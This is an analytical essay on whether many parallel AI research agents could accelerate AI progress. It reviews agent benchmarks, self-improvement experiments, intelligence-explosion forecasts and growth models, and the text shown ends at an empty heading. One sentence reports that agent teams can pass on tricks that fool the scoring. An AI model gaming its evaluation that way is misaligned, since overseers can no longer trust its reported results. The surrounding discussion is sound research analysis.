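The best size for a team should depend on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same tools, prompts and amount of computing. They concluded that coordination lowers performance when it doesn't fit the structure of the task. Teams should therefore do best on work that splits into separate parts, and may do worse than a single agent when each step depends on the result of the one before.

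### When parallel experiments made results worse

An agent also needs some skill to run experiments in parallel. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to invent a method that beat the older ones. An agent using GPT-5, a model from August 2025, managed this in only one of 15 runs.

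Another version of the agent could start several training runs at once and check on them later. Its average score, as a fraction of the score of the paper's own method, was 0.13, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary agent. It completed 11% of the sub-tasks, compared with 26.5%. On one task it launched three jobs, found their logs empty, took this for failure and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the test seems to have consisted of one run per task and scores varied greatly between runs. But the records of the runs make it fairly clear that the agent did worse because it spent its time managing jobs instead of exploring more ideas.

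In the 16-GPU experiment described earlier, SkyPilot's agent had much less trouble. It submitted about 910 experiments in eight hours, and about 700 gave valid results. The failure in ResearchGym therefore looks like a weakness of one agent, which better models can overcome.

### How parallel trials change the search

The SkyPilot experiment used autoresearch, a program by Karpathy in which a coding agent edits a training script, trains a small model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the model improves. In Karpathy's first overnight run, the agent found about 20 improvements, which together cut 11% from the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level.

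With 16 GPUs, the agent ran experiments in batches of 10 to 13, whereas with one GPU it has to try one change at a time. It could test every combination of three values of one setting and four of another in a single batch, which reveals changes that help only in combination. It also tried six model widths in one batch and saw at once that wider models did better. SkyPilot suggests that an agent with one GPU might have tried a slightly wider model, seen no gain and given up on the idea.

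At about six minutes per batch, the 910 experiments fit into roughly 80 successive rounds. The agent made far fewer decisions in sequence than a one-GPU agent would have, but had more evidence for each. The reported ninefold speed-up warrants some caution. It equals the increase in experiments per hour, from about 10 to 90, so the simulated comparison apparently assumed that a one-GPU agent would need just as many experiments. A real one could choose each experiment after seeing the previous outcome and might need fewer, or it might get stuck and never reach the same result.

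The gains had also nearly stopped by the end of the eight hours. The first 200 or so experiments lowered the error score by 0.022, the next 220 by 0.004, the 280 after that by 0.003, and the last 200 by almost nothing. SkyPilot concluded that further progress would need new architectural ideas or longer training. With 160 GPUs, the agent would probably have reached the same plateau sooner.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared search strategies more carefully, by running six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks with the same language model and tools and 100 experiments per run. The scores below are average improvements over the starting program, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best possible results.

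| Agent | How it searches | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Keeps several branches open and extends the most promising | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Always builds on the best result so far | 0.192 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Pursues a batch of ideas separately, without feedback between them | 0.132 |

Autoresearch follows a single chain, and it gained almost 50% more than the agent that pursued its ideas separately, with the same number of experiments. This is some evidence that building on earlier results matters, though the agents also differed in their prompts and memory. Separate lines of work could still finish earlier if they ran in parallel, but the test did not measure this.

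A single chain worked best on tasks where small changes often helped. On tasks where most changes failed, autoresearch dropped from first place to sixth, and strategies that kept several branches open tended to do better. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts with a single chain and branches out when progress stalls. Its advantage was small, with a score of 0.208, and they had designed it after studying results on the same 18 tasks.

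The search for a new paradigm is presumably one of these harder cases, since LeCun's kind of network took a long time to beat its rivals. If so, continuing to explore many branches should be worth more there than in tuning a training program. But somebody would have to fund those branches during the years when they show no gain.

### Seven rewrites in eight days

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the company Weco in which one agent repeatedly rewrote the program that controls another, including how the second agent searches and what it remembers. The language models did not change. The system graded every new version on a set of AI research tasks and kept it only if it beat the best version so far. Each improvement then became the starting point for the next.

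The agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, and the system kept seven. On four benchmarks not used for selection, the final version matched or beat an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years.

We estimate that enough extra copies would have cut the work from nearly seven days to about 14 hours, a speed-up of about 12. Each proposal took just under two hours, most of which probably went on grading, and the seventh success was the 85th proposal. If enough copies had tried different rewrites of the current version at the same time, each success would have taken one round of about two hours. Adding even more copies could have shortened the work only by speeding up the grading or by finding a better rewrite in each round.

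The estimate is rough. The agent could read its earlier proposals and their grades, and copies working at the same time would not have had those lessons. But nobody tested whether the seven rewrites depended on one another. If some would have worked in any order, as many of the speedrun improvements probably would have, copies could have found them in fewer rounds. Luck also mattered, since two more runs of the same kind kept only two and four rewrites.

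### How alike the copies are

All such estimates assume that extra copies try different things. Garikaparthi and colleagues checked this by comparing the methods that agents invented in separate runs. In more than 20 runs on continual learning, in which a model has to learn new things without forgetting old ones, the agents gave their methods different names, such as CoSiLoRA and ELoRA, but every method combined small sets of add-on weights with a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier learning. Agents on the other tasks also mostly produced variations of one idea, even though their instructions encouraged them to look for ideas in the literature. They tended to settle early on one approach, often influenced by the older methods in the code they received.

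Twenty runs that try the same idea count as roughly one in the search for ideas, so λ there is close to zero. Extra runs still helped, because the agents often failed to make their idea work. The average run scored 0.39, but the best of three scored 0.76 on average. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 of model use brought no improvement. Several fresh attempts were therefore more useful than one longer attempt, but in the speedrun a single long run probably did better than many short ones would have.

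Better ideas alone would not have been enough for these agents. When Garikaparthi and colleagues told them the main idea of the missing method, the average score rose only to 0.53. On the two tasks where an agent implemented the idea successfully, it still did worse than the older methods. Newer models are much better at running experiments, so a lack of different ideas may now limit them more.

More capable agents may even resemble each other more. Srikanth and colleagues gave their agents a weather-forecasting program to improve, a kind of problem that had not appeared during the rewriting. In every run, the two improved versions made the same family of changes and achieved nearly identical gains. The original agent and the one built by Weco's staff found a comparable solution in one run at most. If those changes were the best available, it is a good sign that the improved agents found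 them so reliably, but it also means that a second copy would have added nothing.

A single agent's search can also be narrow. Zou and colleagues grouped the programs from each run into families by code structure. On average, 100 experiments produced only about three to seven families, depending on the agent. The number of families barely correlated with the final result. Agents did slightly better when they moved far from the starting program and concentrated on a few directions. This comparison concerns variety within a run, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from having different agents in a team.

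### Shared findings and assigned roles

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-RSI*, tested whether four agents do better if they share findings and take on different roles. The agents wrote kernels, small programs that run on a GPU, and tried to make them as fast as possible. Each agent worked on the whole problem for an hour. In the full system, a leader agent gives each team member a profile that suggests which kinds of ideas to pursue. It passes an unsolved difficulty to at most one other agent, so that the whole team doesn't work on the same bug. Findings that seem to work can go to more of the team, along with the conditions under which they were tested.

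The table shows the best kernel's running time in milliseconds for two OpenAI models on four problems. GPT-5.6 Luna failed on one problem under every arrangement.

| Model and problem | Four independent agents | Sharing only | Sharing and roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, L1P63 | 5.200 | 4.731 | 4.665 |
| GPT-6 Astra, L2P71 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.251 |
| GPT-6 Astra, L3P10 | 8.815 | 7.379 | 6.395 |
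| GPT-6 Astra, L3P19 | 0.482 | 0.479 | 0.473 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, L1P63 | 11.944 | 15.633 | 10.498 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, L2P71 | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.392 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, L3P19 | 1.766 | 1.579 | 1.407 |

Sharing alone helped in five cases and hurt in two. Over all seven, it cut the running time by a geometric mean of only about 2%, while sharing combined with roles cut it by 18%. Each figure comes from a single run, but luck is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Sharing with roles came first in all seven cases, which would have a 1 in 2,187 chance of happening if the three arrangements were equally good.

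It is less certain that the roles worked by making the agents think differently. A profile also contains background knowledge and tested procedures, which could help even if every agent received the same ones. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much the agents' ideas differed or try other team sizes. An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing four agents that share one profile with four that have different profiles.

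It is also unclear why sharing alone did harm. Agents who read each other's findings may soon converge on one approach, as Zhou and colleagues mention. Or a finding from one program may mislead an agent working on another. Zhou and colleagues also cite evidence that teams can pass on tricks that fool the scoring, which would make a large team look more productive than it is.

The full system also beat a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, in all 12 of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, including tests on curating training data and defending a model against misuse. But on the kernel and AI research tasks, each team member had as much time as the single agent, so the team used more computing in total. The results therefore show that a laboratory with spare chips can do better with a team in the same time, but not that a team is the best use of a fixed number of chips.

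### Questions without a score

Nearly all these experiments gave the agents a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) presents two case studies of more open questions. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected the results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, but they suggest that engineering is easier for agents than producing research that experts accept.

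None of these studies tests the making of a new paradigm. ResearchGym comes closest, because its agents had to devise their own methods. In one run, an agent beat the published method for explaining a model's predictions about time series, scoring 0.589 against 0.463. But most of the methods agents invented for that task were variants of an established technique. The agents also had a starting program, a fixed measure of success and at most about a day.

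A direct test would be difficult. The training data of today's models covers every past paradigm, so asking them to rediscover the transformer would mostly test their memory. Garikaparthi and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem, so they chose papers that had probably appeared after the models' training data ended and blocked 160 web addresses that might reveal the answers. To test the making of a paradigm, researchers would need to train a capable model only on text from before the paradigm, then give teams of different sizes enough time and computing power to develop it. They would also have to let some teams pursue approaches that score badly at first.

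## What forecasters dispute about many AI researchers

Forecasters who expect an explosion in AI progress envision far more than eight agents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts about 100 million automated AI researchers in his 2024 essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes about 200,000, each working 50 times as fast as a person. In both forecasts, the automated researchers do a decade or more of research in about a year.

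### A decade of progress in a year

Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods were making AI about ten times more efficient every two years, so a decade of human research would bring a 100,000-fold gain. He thinks automated researchers could probably achieve the same gain in less than a year.

He describes this as a tenfold acceleration from a million times more research effort, which requires little from each extra copy. If 1,000,000^λ = 10, the parallel exponent λ is only 1/6, or about 0.17. The teams of robots had a higher λ, about 0.4, though nobody knows whether that value would hold for a million copies. The forecast would fail if duplication brought λ close to zero, as it did when ResearchGym's agents kept inventing the same method.

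Minimum step times are a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner. A decade of progress fits into a year only if its longest chain of dependent steps contains less than a year of unavoidable waiting. Four consecutive training runs of three months each would fill the year, as would about 120 runs of three days. He considers limited computing for experiments the most important bottleneck, and he relies on small experiments to get around it. He points out that the original transformer needed only eight GPUs for a few days. People at AI laboratories also agreed with him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments could cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

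He adds that some of the biggest breakthroughs were very simple, citing residual connections, which replace f(x) with f(x) + x, and Chinchilla scaling, which he describes as a bug fix. But simple ideas can take a long time to catch on, and Rosenblatt had apparently drawn residual connections half a century before they became standard. Small experiments alone also might not have exposed the mistake that Chinchilla scaling fixed.

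Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury argues that if more researchers would speed up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning should contribute much more to the leading laboratories' progress than they do. Aschenbrenner calls this the best counterargument he has heard. The comparison is not entirely fair, since academics cannot see the laboratories' unpublished work. Academics also have few chips, but that supports Bradbury's point, because millions of automated researchers would also have few chips each.

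### AI 2027 and Amdahl's law

The AI 2027 forecast divides the last part of the path to superintelligence into stages. For each stage, the authors estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help or more computing power, then how much AI would speed them up. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* (2025) collects the median estimates:

| Stage | Years of human research | Speed-up at the start | Speed-up at the end | Months with AI |
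|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 5 | 25 | 4 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 | 250 | 3.5 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 | 250 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Total | 117.4 | | | 9.5 |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the speed-up grows by the same percentage with each unit of work. Adding medians is also not quite valid, as the essay's author acknowledges. Still, the table shows how the forecast fits more than a century of research into less than a year.

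The essay's main objection is that speed-ups this large are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every part of the work. If 1% of the 117 years went no faster than before, that part would take 14 months, and the total would rise from 9.5 months to almost two years. Besides designing and running experiments, AI researchers have to collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of these will be harder to automate than others.

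One commenter replied that the definitions of the milestones already rule this out, because a superhuman AI researcher can do everything the best human researcher can, including the tasks that would otherwise cause delays. Suppose it is no better than a person at 1% of the work, and extra copies do not help with that part. If it runs 30 times as fast as a person, that 1% takes a thirtieth of the time, and the limit on the speed-up rises from 100-fold to 3,000-fold.

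The essay's author accepted this and attributed much of the objection to a misunderstanding of the milestones. The dispute then moved to how long it would take to build an AI system with no serious weaknesses. Until then, Amdahl's law fully applies. An AI that chooses experiments badly does not become a good researcher by choosing them faster, so people would still have to choose them at human speed.

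Another commenter suggested that Amdahl's law might even favour AI, since research presumably takes people a long time because they are bad at some crucial part of it, and AI may be good at that part. The essay's author replied that the activities AI does badly would still limit the overall speed. Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on where AI is weak. Suppose people spend 90% of their time on one activity and 10% on another. If AI does the first 100 times faster and doesn't help with the second, the whole process becomes 9.2 times faster. If it speeds up only the second by the same factor, the whole process becomes just 11% faster.

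AI 2027 also answers that plentiful work of one kind can partly replace scarce work of another. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, Amdahl's formula allows at most a doubling of research speed. But if AI chose experiments so well that a third as many were enough, running them would take only a sixth of the original total time, and research could go up to six times as fast. The formula misses this because it takes the list of tasks as given.

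This kind of replacement works for experiments that a better researcher could skip, but not for a step that must happen at least once, such as the large run that shows whether a new method beats its rivals at full size. The essay's author also expects AI to learn to choose experiments well only after it can carry them out, in which case the benefit would come late.

Even after full automation, experiments still need time and computing. The commenter who defended the milestones agreed that this could matter a great deal, but thought that much better judgement could make a fixed amount of computing more than 100 times as useful. The commenter reasoned that the best employee of an AI company probably uses computing ten times as well as the median one, so an AI ahead of the best employee by two such gaps would use it 100 times as well as that employee. This argument extends a guess about human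 differences far beyond the human range. The commenter also thought AI 2027's speed-ups were too high and its estimates of human research time somewhat too long, and on balance expected slower progress than the scenario describes.

The AI 2027 team later moved partly towards its critics' view. Its new model, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding several years later than the old one had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

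### Greenblatt's three companies

The number of 200,000 researchers at 50 times human speed comes from AI 2027, but Greenblatt and Lifland use it for a different argument. They compare a fully automated company with an ordinary future AI company and an imaginary slow one:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
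| Quality of staff | Median of a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company that has hired rapidly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's staff work so fast that they experience one calendar year as 50 years. The three companies have different numbers of chips so that each gets the same total amount of computing.

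The argument starts with SlowCorp, which most people would expect to achieve little in its week. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of a year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so anyone who expects SlowCorp to struggle should also expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland's own best guess is 20 times.

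The steps are similar in size only because the exponent for extra staff falls from 0.7 to 0.3 as the company grows. A fivefold increase in staff at the first exponent therefore counts for about as much as a fiftyfold increase at the second (5^0.7 is about 3.1, and 50^0.3 is about 3.2). Working time rises fiftyfold in both steps and carries no penalty.

They are right to treat speed differently. A researcher who works 50 times faster does the same things in the same order and can use each result in the next step, so the extra speed adds no duplication. If the exponent of 0.3 applies only to the number of copies, AutomatedCorp has 50 × 50^0.3, or about 160, times as much effective labour as NormalCorp. If it applied to speed as well, the figure would be 2,500^0.3, or about 10.

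Greenblatt and Lifland's estimate of a 20-fold gain is well below 160, even before counting the better quality of the staff, because thinking faster does not make chips faster. In the chain formula, a 160-fold faster search gives a 20-fold overall gain if minimum step times take up about 4% of NormalCorp's time. At 10%, the gain would be a little over nine-fold. To AutomatedCorp's staff, a three-month training run would seem to last more than 12 years. Greenblatt and Lifland therefore have to assume that the company could finish long runs sooner by spreading them over more chips, which works only within the limits on parallel training.

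The two steps might differ in size for several reasons. A week may be an unnaturally short time to start and finish anything. Losing the best researchers may hurt more than bringing everyone else up to their level helps. Greenblatt and Lifland also discuss a farmer with the right balance of land and water, for whom a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing power it uses has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet without making either people or chips useless.

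That growth took over a decade, though, and researchers changed their methods along the way. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per employee and only a week to use them, with methods designed for quite different conditions. A company that had always worked that way would have automated more of its experiments and learned to train large models within days. Such a company would surely do better than the SlowCorp most people imagine, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of faster staff. But AutomatedCorp would also have 50 years of working time to adapt its own methods.

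Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the copies think differently enough to find the best ideas. Results from today's agents give some reason to doubt that, but the copies contribute only the factor of 3.2, and the 50-fold speed would remain even if they added nothing. Identical copies would be a bigger problem if they all overlooked an idea that the next step required.

### An earlier version of the argument

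Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made the same distinction between speed and numbers in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson in December 2008. Commenting on Yudkowsky's blog post "Underconstrained Abstractions", Hanson explained that the simplest economic models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. Yudkowsky replied that nine women cannot have a baby in one month, and that a hundred times as many people achieve much less than the original number working a hundred times as long.

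He also suggested that this is because each generation in science picks the best ideas of the last one and builds on them. More time would then allow more generations, while more people would only improve the best idea in each.

How much extra researchers improve the best idea depends on how the value of ideas varies. If it follows a bell curve centred on zero, the best of 10,000 ideas is on average about 1.5 times as good as the best of 100. If it follows a power law in which ideas at least twice as good are a quarter as common, the best of 10,000 is about ten times as good. A hundred times as many researchers would then count as ten times as many, which corresponds to λ = 0.5. Exceptional ideas therefore make extra researchers much more useful than Yudkowsky's comparison with pregnancy suggests.

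Yudkowsky then considered researchers who run on chips that become 100 times faster. They could run 100 times as fast, increase their number 100 times, or do some of both. Since they would choose whatever worked best, he argued, the effect must be at least as strong as that of a hundredfold increase in speed.

That holds only if nothing else limits the research. In a post the next day, he also gave his imaginary researchers fast robots and sensors, and noted that if the robots and sensors were the real limit, their speed would set the pace of the research. He called the scenario unrealistic, and less interesting than smarter minds because a chimpanzee could not do in a hundred years what a person does in 95.

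### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) asked people who work in the field. In March 2024 it interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 AI copies replace each employee, each with the same skills and 30 times the speed. The copies have their own chips, while computing for experiments and training grows as it did before. The table converts the researchers' answers into speed-ups:

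| Researcher | One of their past projects | Overall progress | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

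If research consisted only of thinking, the 30-fold speed would make it 30 times faster even if the extra copies added nothing. Every estimate of overall progress is lower than that, so duplication among the copies cannot be the main reason for the researchers' caution. Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said experiments were already backed up waiting for chips. Another pointed out that robotics needs data from the physical world, which arrives very slowly compared with thinking this fast. One worried that copies would create work for one another, for example by having to review each other's code.

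They disagreed most about how much better the copies could use the available computing. One researcher expected a 5% gain from running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible, while another expected a tenfold gain. Small experiments need little computing and mostly take up people's time writing code, so abundant labour should help with them most. But one researcher warned that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, might not improve models as small as GPT-1 or GPT-2, though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

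Only one of the five researchers is reported as discussing a new paradigm. This researcher expected a shift comparable to the transformer within three to ten years, and thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work that followed. The early speedrun records fit that expectation, since gains came quickly while many known methods were still untried. It is unclear from the researcher's answer whether the copies would make the shift happen sooner. Forethought cautions that it found the five through its own contacts and that they probably expect faster progress than the field as a whole.

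### Finding the next paradigm

Liang thinks extra copies would not help to find new architectures or new ways of training, because insight is fundamentally serial. His model does not support that conclusion. It treats a project as E decisions, some of which are novel, meaning that the AI cannot predict what its user wants. A person has to specify the novel ones, check and correct the results, and divide up the work. Liang assumes that the effort each of these jobs takes is proportional to E, so total human effort must be too, a step he calls bookkeeping.

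Nothing in the model makes one insight wait for another. In fact, Liang assumes that the decisions are roughly independent. When he extends the model to a team of n people, each with AI agents, the time they need is

T(n) = cE/n + βn + γnτ

where c is the human effort per decision, τ is how much the agents multiply each person's output, and β and γ set the costs of coordinating people and combining their work. The first term includes the effort spent on novel decisions, and it shrinks in proportion to n. For 5,000 decisions, the fastest team has 100 people without AI and 18 with the strongest agents he considers. Coordination costs prevent larger teams from being faster, and serial insight plays no part.

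He introduces the serial chain only when he discusses the model's implications, where he supposes, without measuring it, that about 10% of scientific work is serial insight. By Amdahl's law, that share would limit the speed-up to tenfold and shorten a century to ten years. He would also have to show that each insight takes a minimum time, as the last steps of quantum mechanics perhaps did, because extra searchers could otherwise help find each one sooner. Liang agrees that speed would help, because a system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of serial thinking in a few days.

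He also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that if parallel work helped, laboratories would already have moved thousands of researchers onto their hardest problems. But good researchers are scarce and expensive, so a laboratory might not do this even if it would save time. Scarcity and expense would matter less if the laboratory could make copies of an AI researcher.

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" also lists serial dependence as one limit on how fast AI could advance science. The argument is strong in biology, where researchers may have to wait for cells to grow or a clinical trial to end before they can start the next experiment. Many AI experiments take minutes or days, so the same number of sequential experiments would cause much less delay.

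Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in "Foom and Doom" (2025) that a new paradigm might need little further research to become very powerful. AI 2027, by contrast, estimates that getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence would take more than a century of human research. If the remaining work took, say, 30 years of one person's time, 300 people could finish it in five or six weeks with no duplication, or in about 21 months at λ = 0.5. Human researchers could then do it themselves, and millions of AI copies would save little time. Copies could still make a large difference before the central idea appeared, if they did not all share the old paradigm's assumptions.

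The history of deep learning is mostly evidence against Byrnes. Some of its long delay came from a lack of chips and data, which might already be available for a new paradigm. But the large efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues estimated came after researchers knew how to train networks with many layers. Quantum mechanics fits Byrnes's view better, since Heisenberg went from his first paper on the subject to the spectrum of helium in only a year.

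## Growth models with and without a ceiling on parallel research

The exponents in Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison are guesses, as are most of the numbers in these forecasts. Economists approach the question with growth models, which compare how quickly ideas become harder to find with how quickly research effort grows. Most of these models put no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, but Trammell proposed one in July 2026 that does.

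### The explosion condition

The standard model goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995. Let A be the level of technology, such as how much AI software can do with a fixed amount of computing, and let R be the amount of research under way. Apart from a constant, the growth rate of A is

g = A^(−β) × R^λ

where λ is the parallel exponent and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β = 0.4, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 24% unless research increases. With human researchers, technology therefore keeps growing steadily only if their number keeps growing too. If R grows by 2% a year, A eventually grows by about 2% × λ/β.

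Full automation changes this because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If R is proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress gradually slows when λ is smaller than β, but when λ is larger, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and A reaches infinity after a time of 1/((λ − β)g₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and an initial growth rate of one doubling every six months, that takes 3.6 years. The model leaves out the physical limits that would slow progress before A became infinite.

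### Eth and Davidson's estimates

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the condition with a toy example in Forethought's 2025 report on the software intelligence explosion. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers software efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

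They summarise the balance with a number r, the number of times software doubles when the cumulative amount of research doubles. In the standard model r corresponds to λ/β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. Their central estimates, most of them from Epoch AI, vary widely:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
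| Solvers for logical satisfiability | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The range for computer vision alone is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 to account for improvements these figures miss, such as better prompting and new capabilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, which a software intelligence explosion would lack. They conclude that an explosion is reasonably likely but that nobody can be confident either way.

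In the toy example, each researcher writes a paper a month however many colleagues there are, so λ = 1. According to a note, one of the graphs leaves out "stepping on toes", the economists' name for duplicated work. Duplication affects the speed of an explosion more than whether one happens, because an r measured from past research already includes the duplication among those researchers. The speed depends on λ − β. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last when λ = 1, but 93% as long when λ = 0.3.

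### Several feedback loops at once

AI could also improve technologies other than AI software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises the productivity of research in others. It adds an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns, even where one loop alone would be too weak. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not change the result as long as automation of the rest advances fast enough.

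Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* draws on related mathematical work to give rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for the software loop, 65% for the loop through better chip technology, and 80% for the loop through chip production. The two chip loops would be slower because they depend on designing and building things, but they would also supply the extra chips that a software-only explosion lacks.

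None of these figures describes the present, when people still do much of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Trammell co-wrote, estimates how strong the loop is now. On its rough calibration, progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though the figure seems to be rising.

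Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate what might happen after full automation. They average estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as they assume, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months. The estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% interval for r lies entirely above 1 in only one of the three fields.

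### Any speed, with enough researchers

With a fixed λ above zero, enough researchers would produce any desired speed. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. With their λ of 1.40, a thousandfold increase would make progress almost 16,000 times as fast, and software that had doubled every 4.5 months would double every 12 minutes. They do not predict this initial jump, because they start their calculation from today's pace. They also point out that economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, and that the models break down when labour becomes unlimited.

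The problem remains for any positive exponent λ, because lowering it only raises the number of researchers needed. In this kind of model, enough researchers can also make up for any lack of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that, in the usual version, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

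The chain formula gives a different result because it includes minimum step times. Suppose every doubling of A requires at least one month-long experiment. Then A can double at most once a month, whatever the values of λ and β. That would be fast by today's standards, but it would not be an explosion unless the experiments became shorter.

### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell builds such a limit into a growth model in his paper "The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D". He replaces R with effective research, which is the lesser of raw research input and what he calls parallelization technology. This technology consists of the tools and methods that let researchers divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. One of his examples is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. Once raw input exceeds what the technology can support, more researchers add nothing until the technology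 improves.

More chips would not get around this, as he shows with an extreme case. If each of a model's ten trillion weights could take only two values, there would still be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to try all at once. So researchers have to choose what to try, and earlier results help them choose.

Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the conventional conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate forever.

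A numerical illustration makes the cases easier to compare. The numbers are invented and are not Trammell's. Let λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, let R grow in proportion to A, and let the ceiling grow as A^θ. When the ceiling binds, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λθ − β). Suppose it binds from the start, when software is doubling at a rate of once every six months:

| θ | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Years until A is 1,000 times larger | What happens later |
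|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 2.7 | Infinite after 3.6 years |
| 0.8 | 95% | 3.8 | Infinite after 9 years |
| 2/3 | 100% | 5.0 | Steady growth |
| 0.5 | 107% | 7.2 | Growth slows down |

The dividing line is θ = β/λ, here 2/3. At that value the ceiling rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In his second case, he seems to compare parallelization technology with the "frontier" in this same sense, meaning that the technology has to outpace the amount of research that steady growth requires.

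The height of the ceiling matters as well as its growth. If automation multiplied the number of researchers by 1,000 and all of them could work usefully, growth in this example would at once become 63 times as fast. If only 30 times as many could work usefully with today's methods, growth would become 7.7 times as fast, and the remaining copies would add nothing until methods improved. A laboratory could therefore see a large initial jump even if no explosion follows. The size of that jump may matter more to somebody waiting for a new paradigm than whether growth eventually becomes infinite.

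The current height of the ceiling is hard to estimate, partly because research has rarely reached it. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, even a perfect estimate of λ from historical data would not show how high the ceiling is, because the data come from a period when it did not limit progress. The last steps in developing quantum mechanics might be an exception, since each took four or five months even though many more physicists had joined the field.

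### Replies to the ceiling

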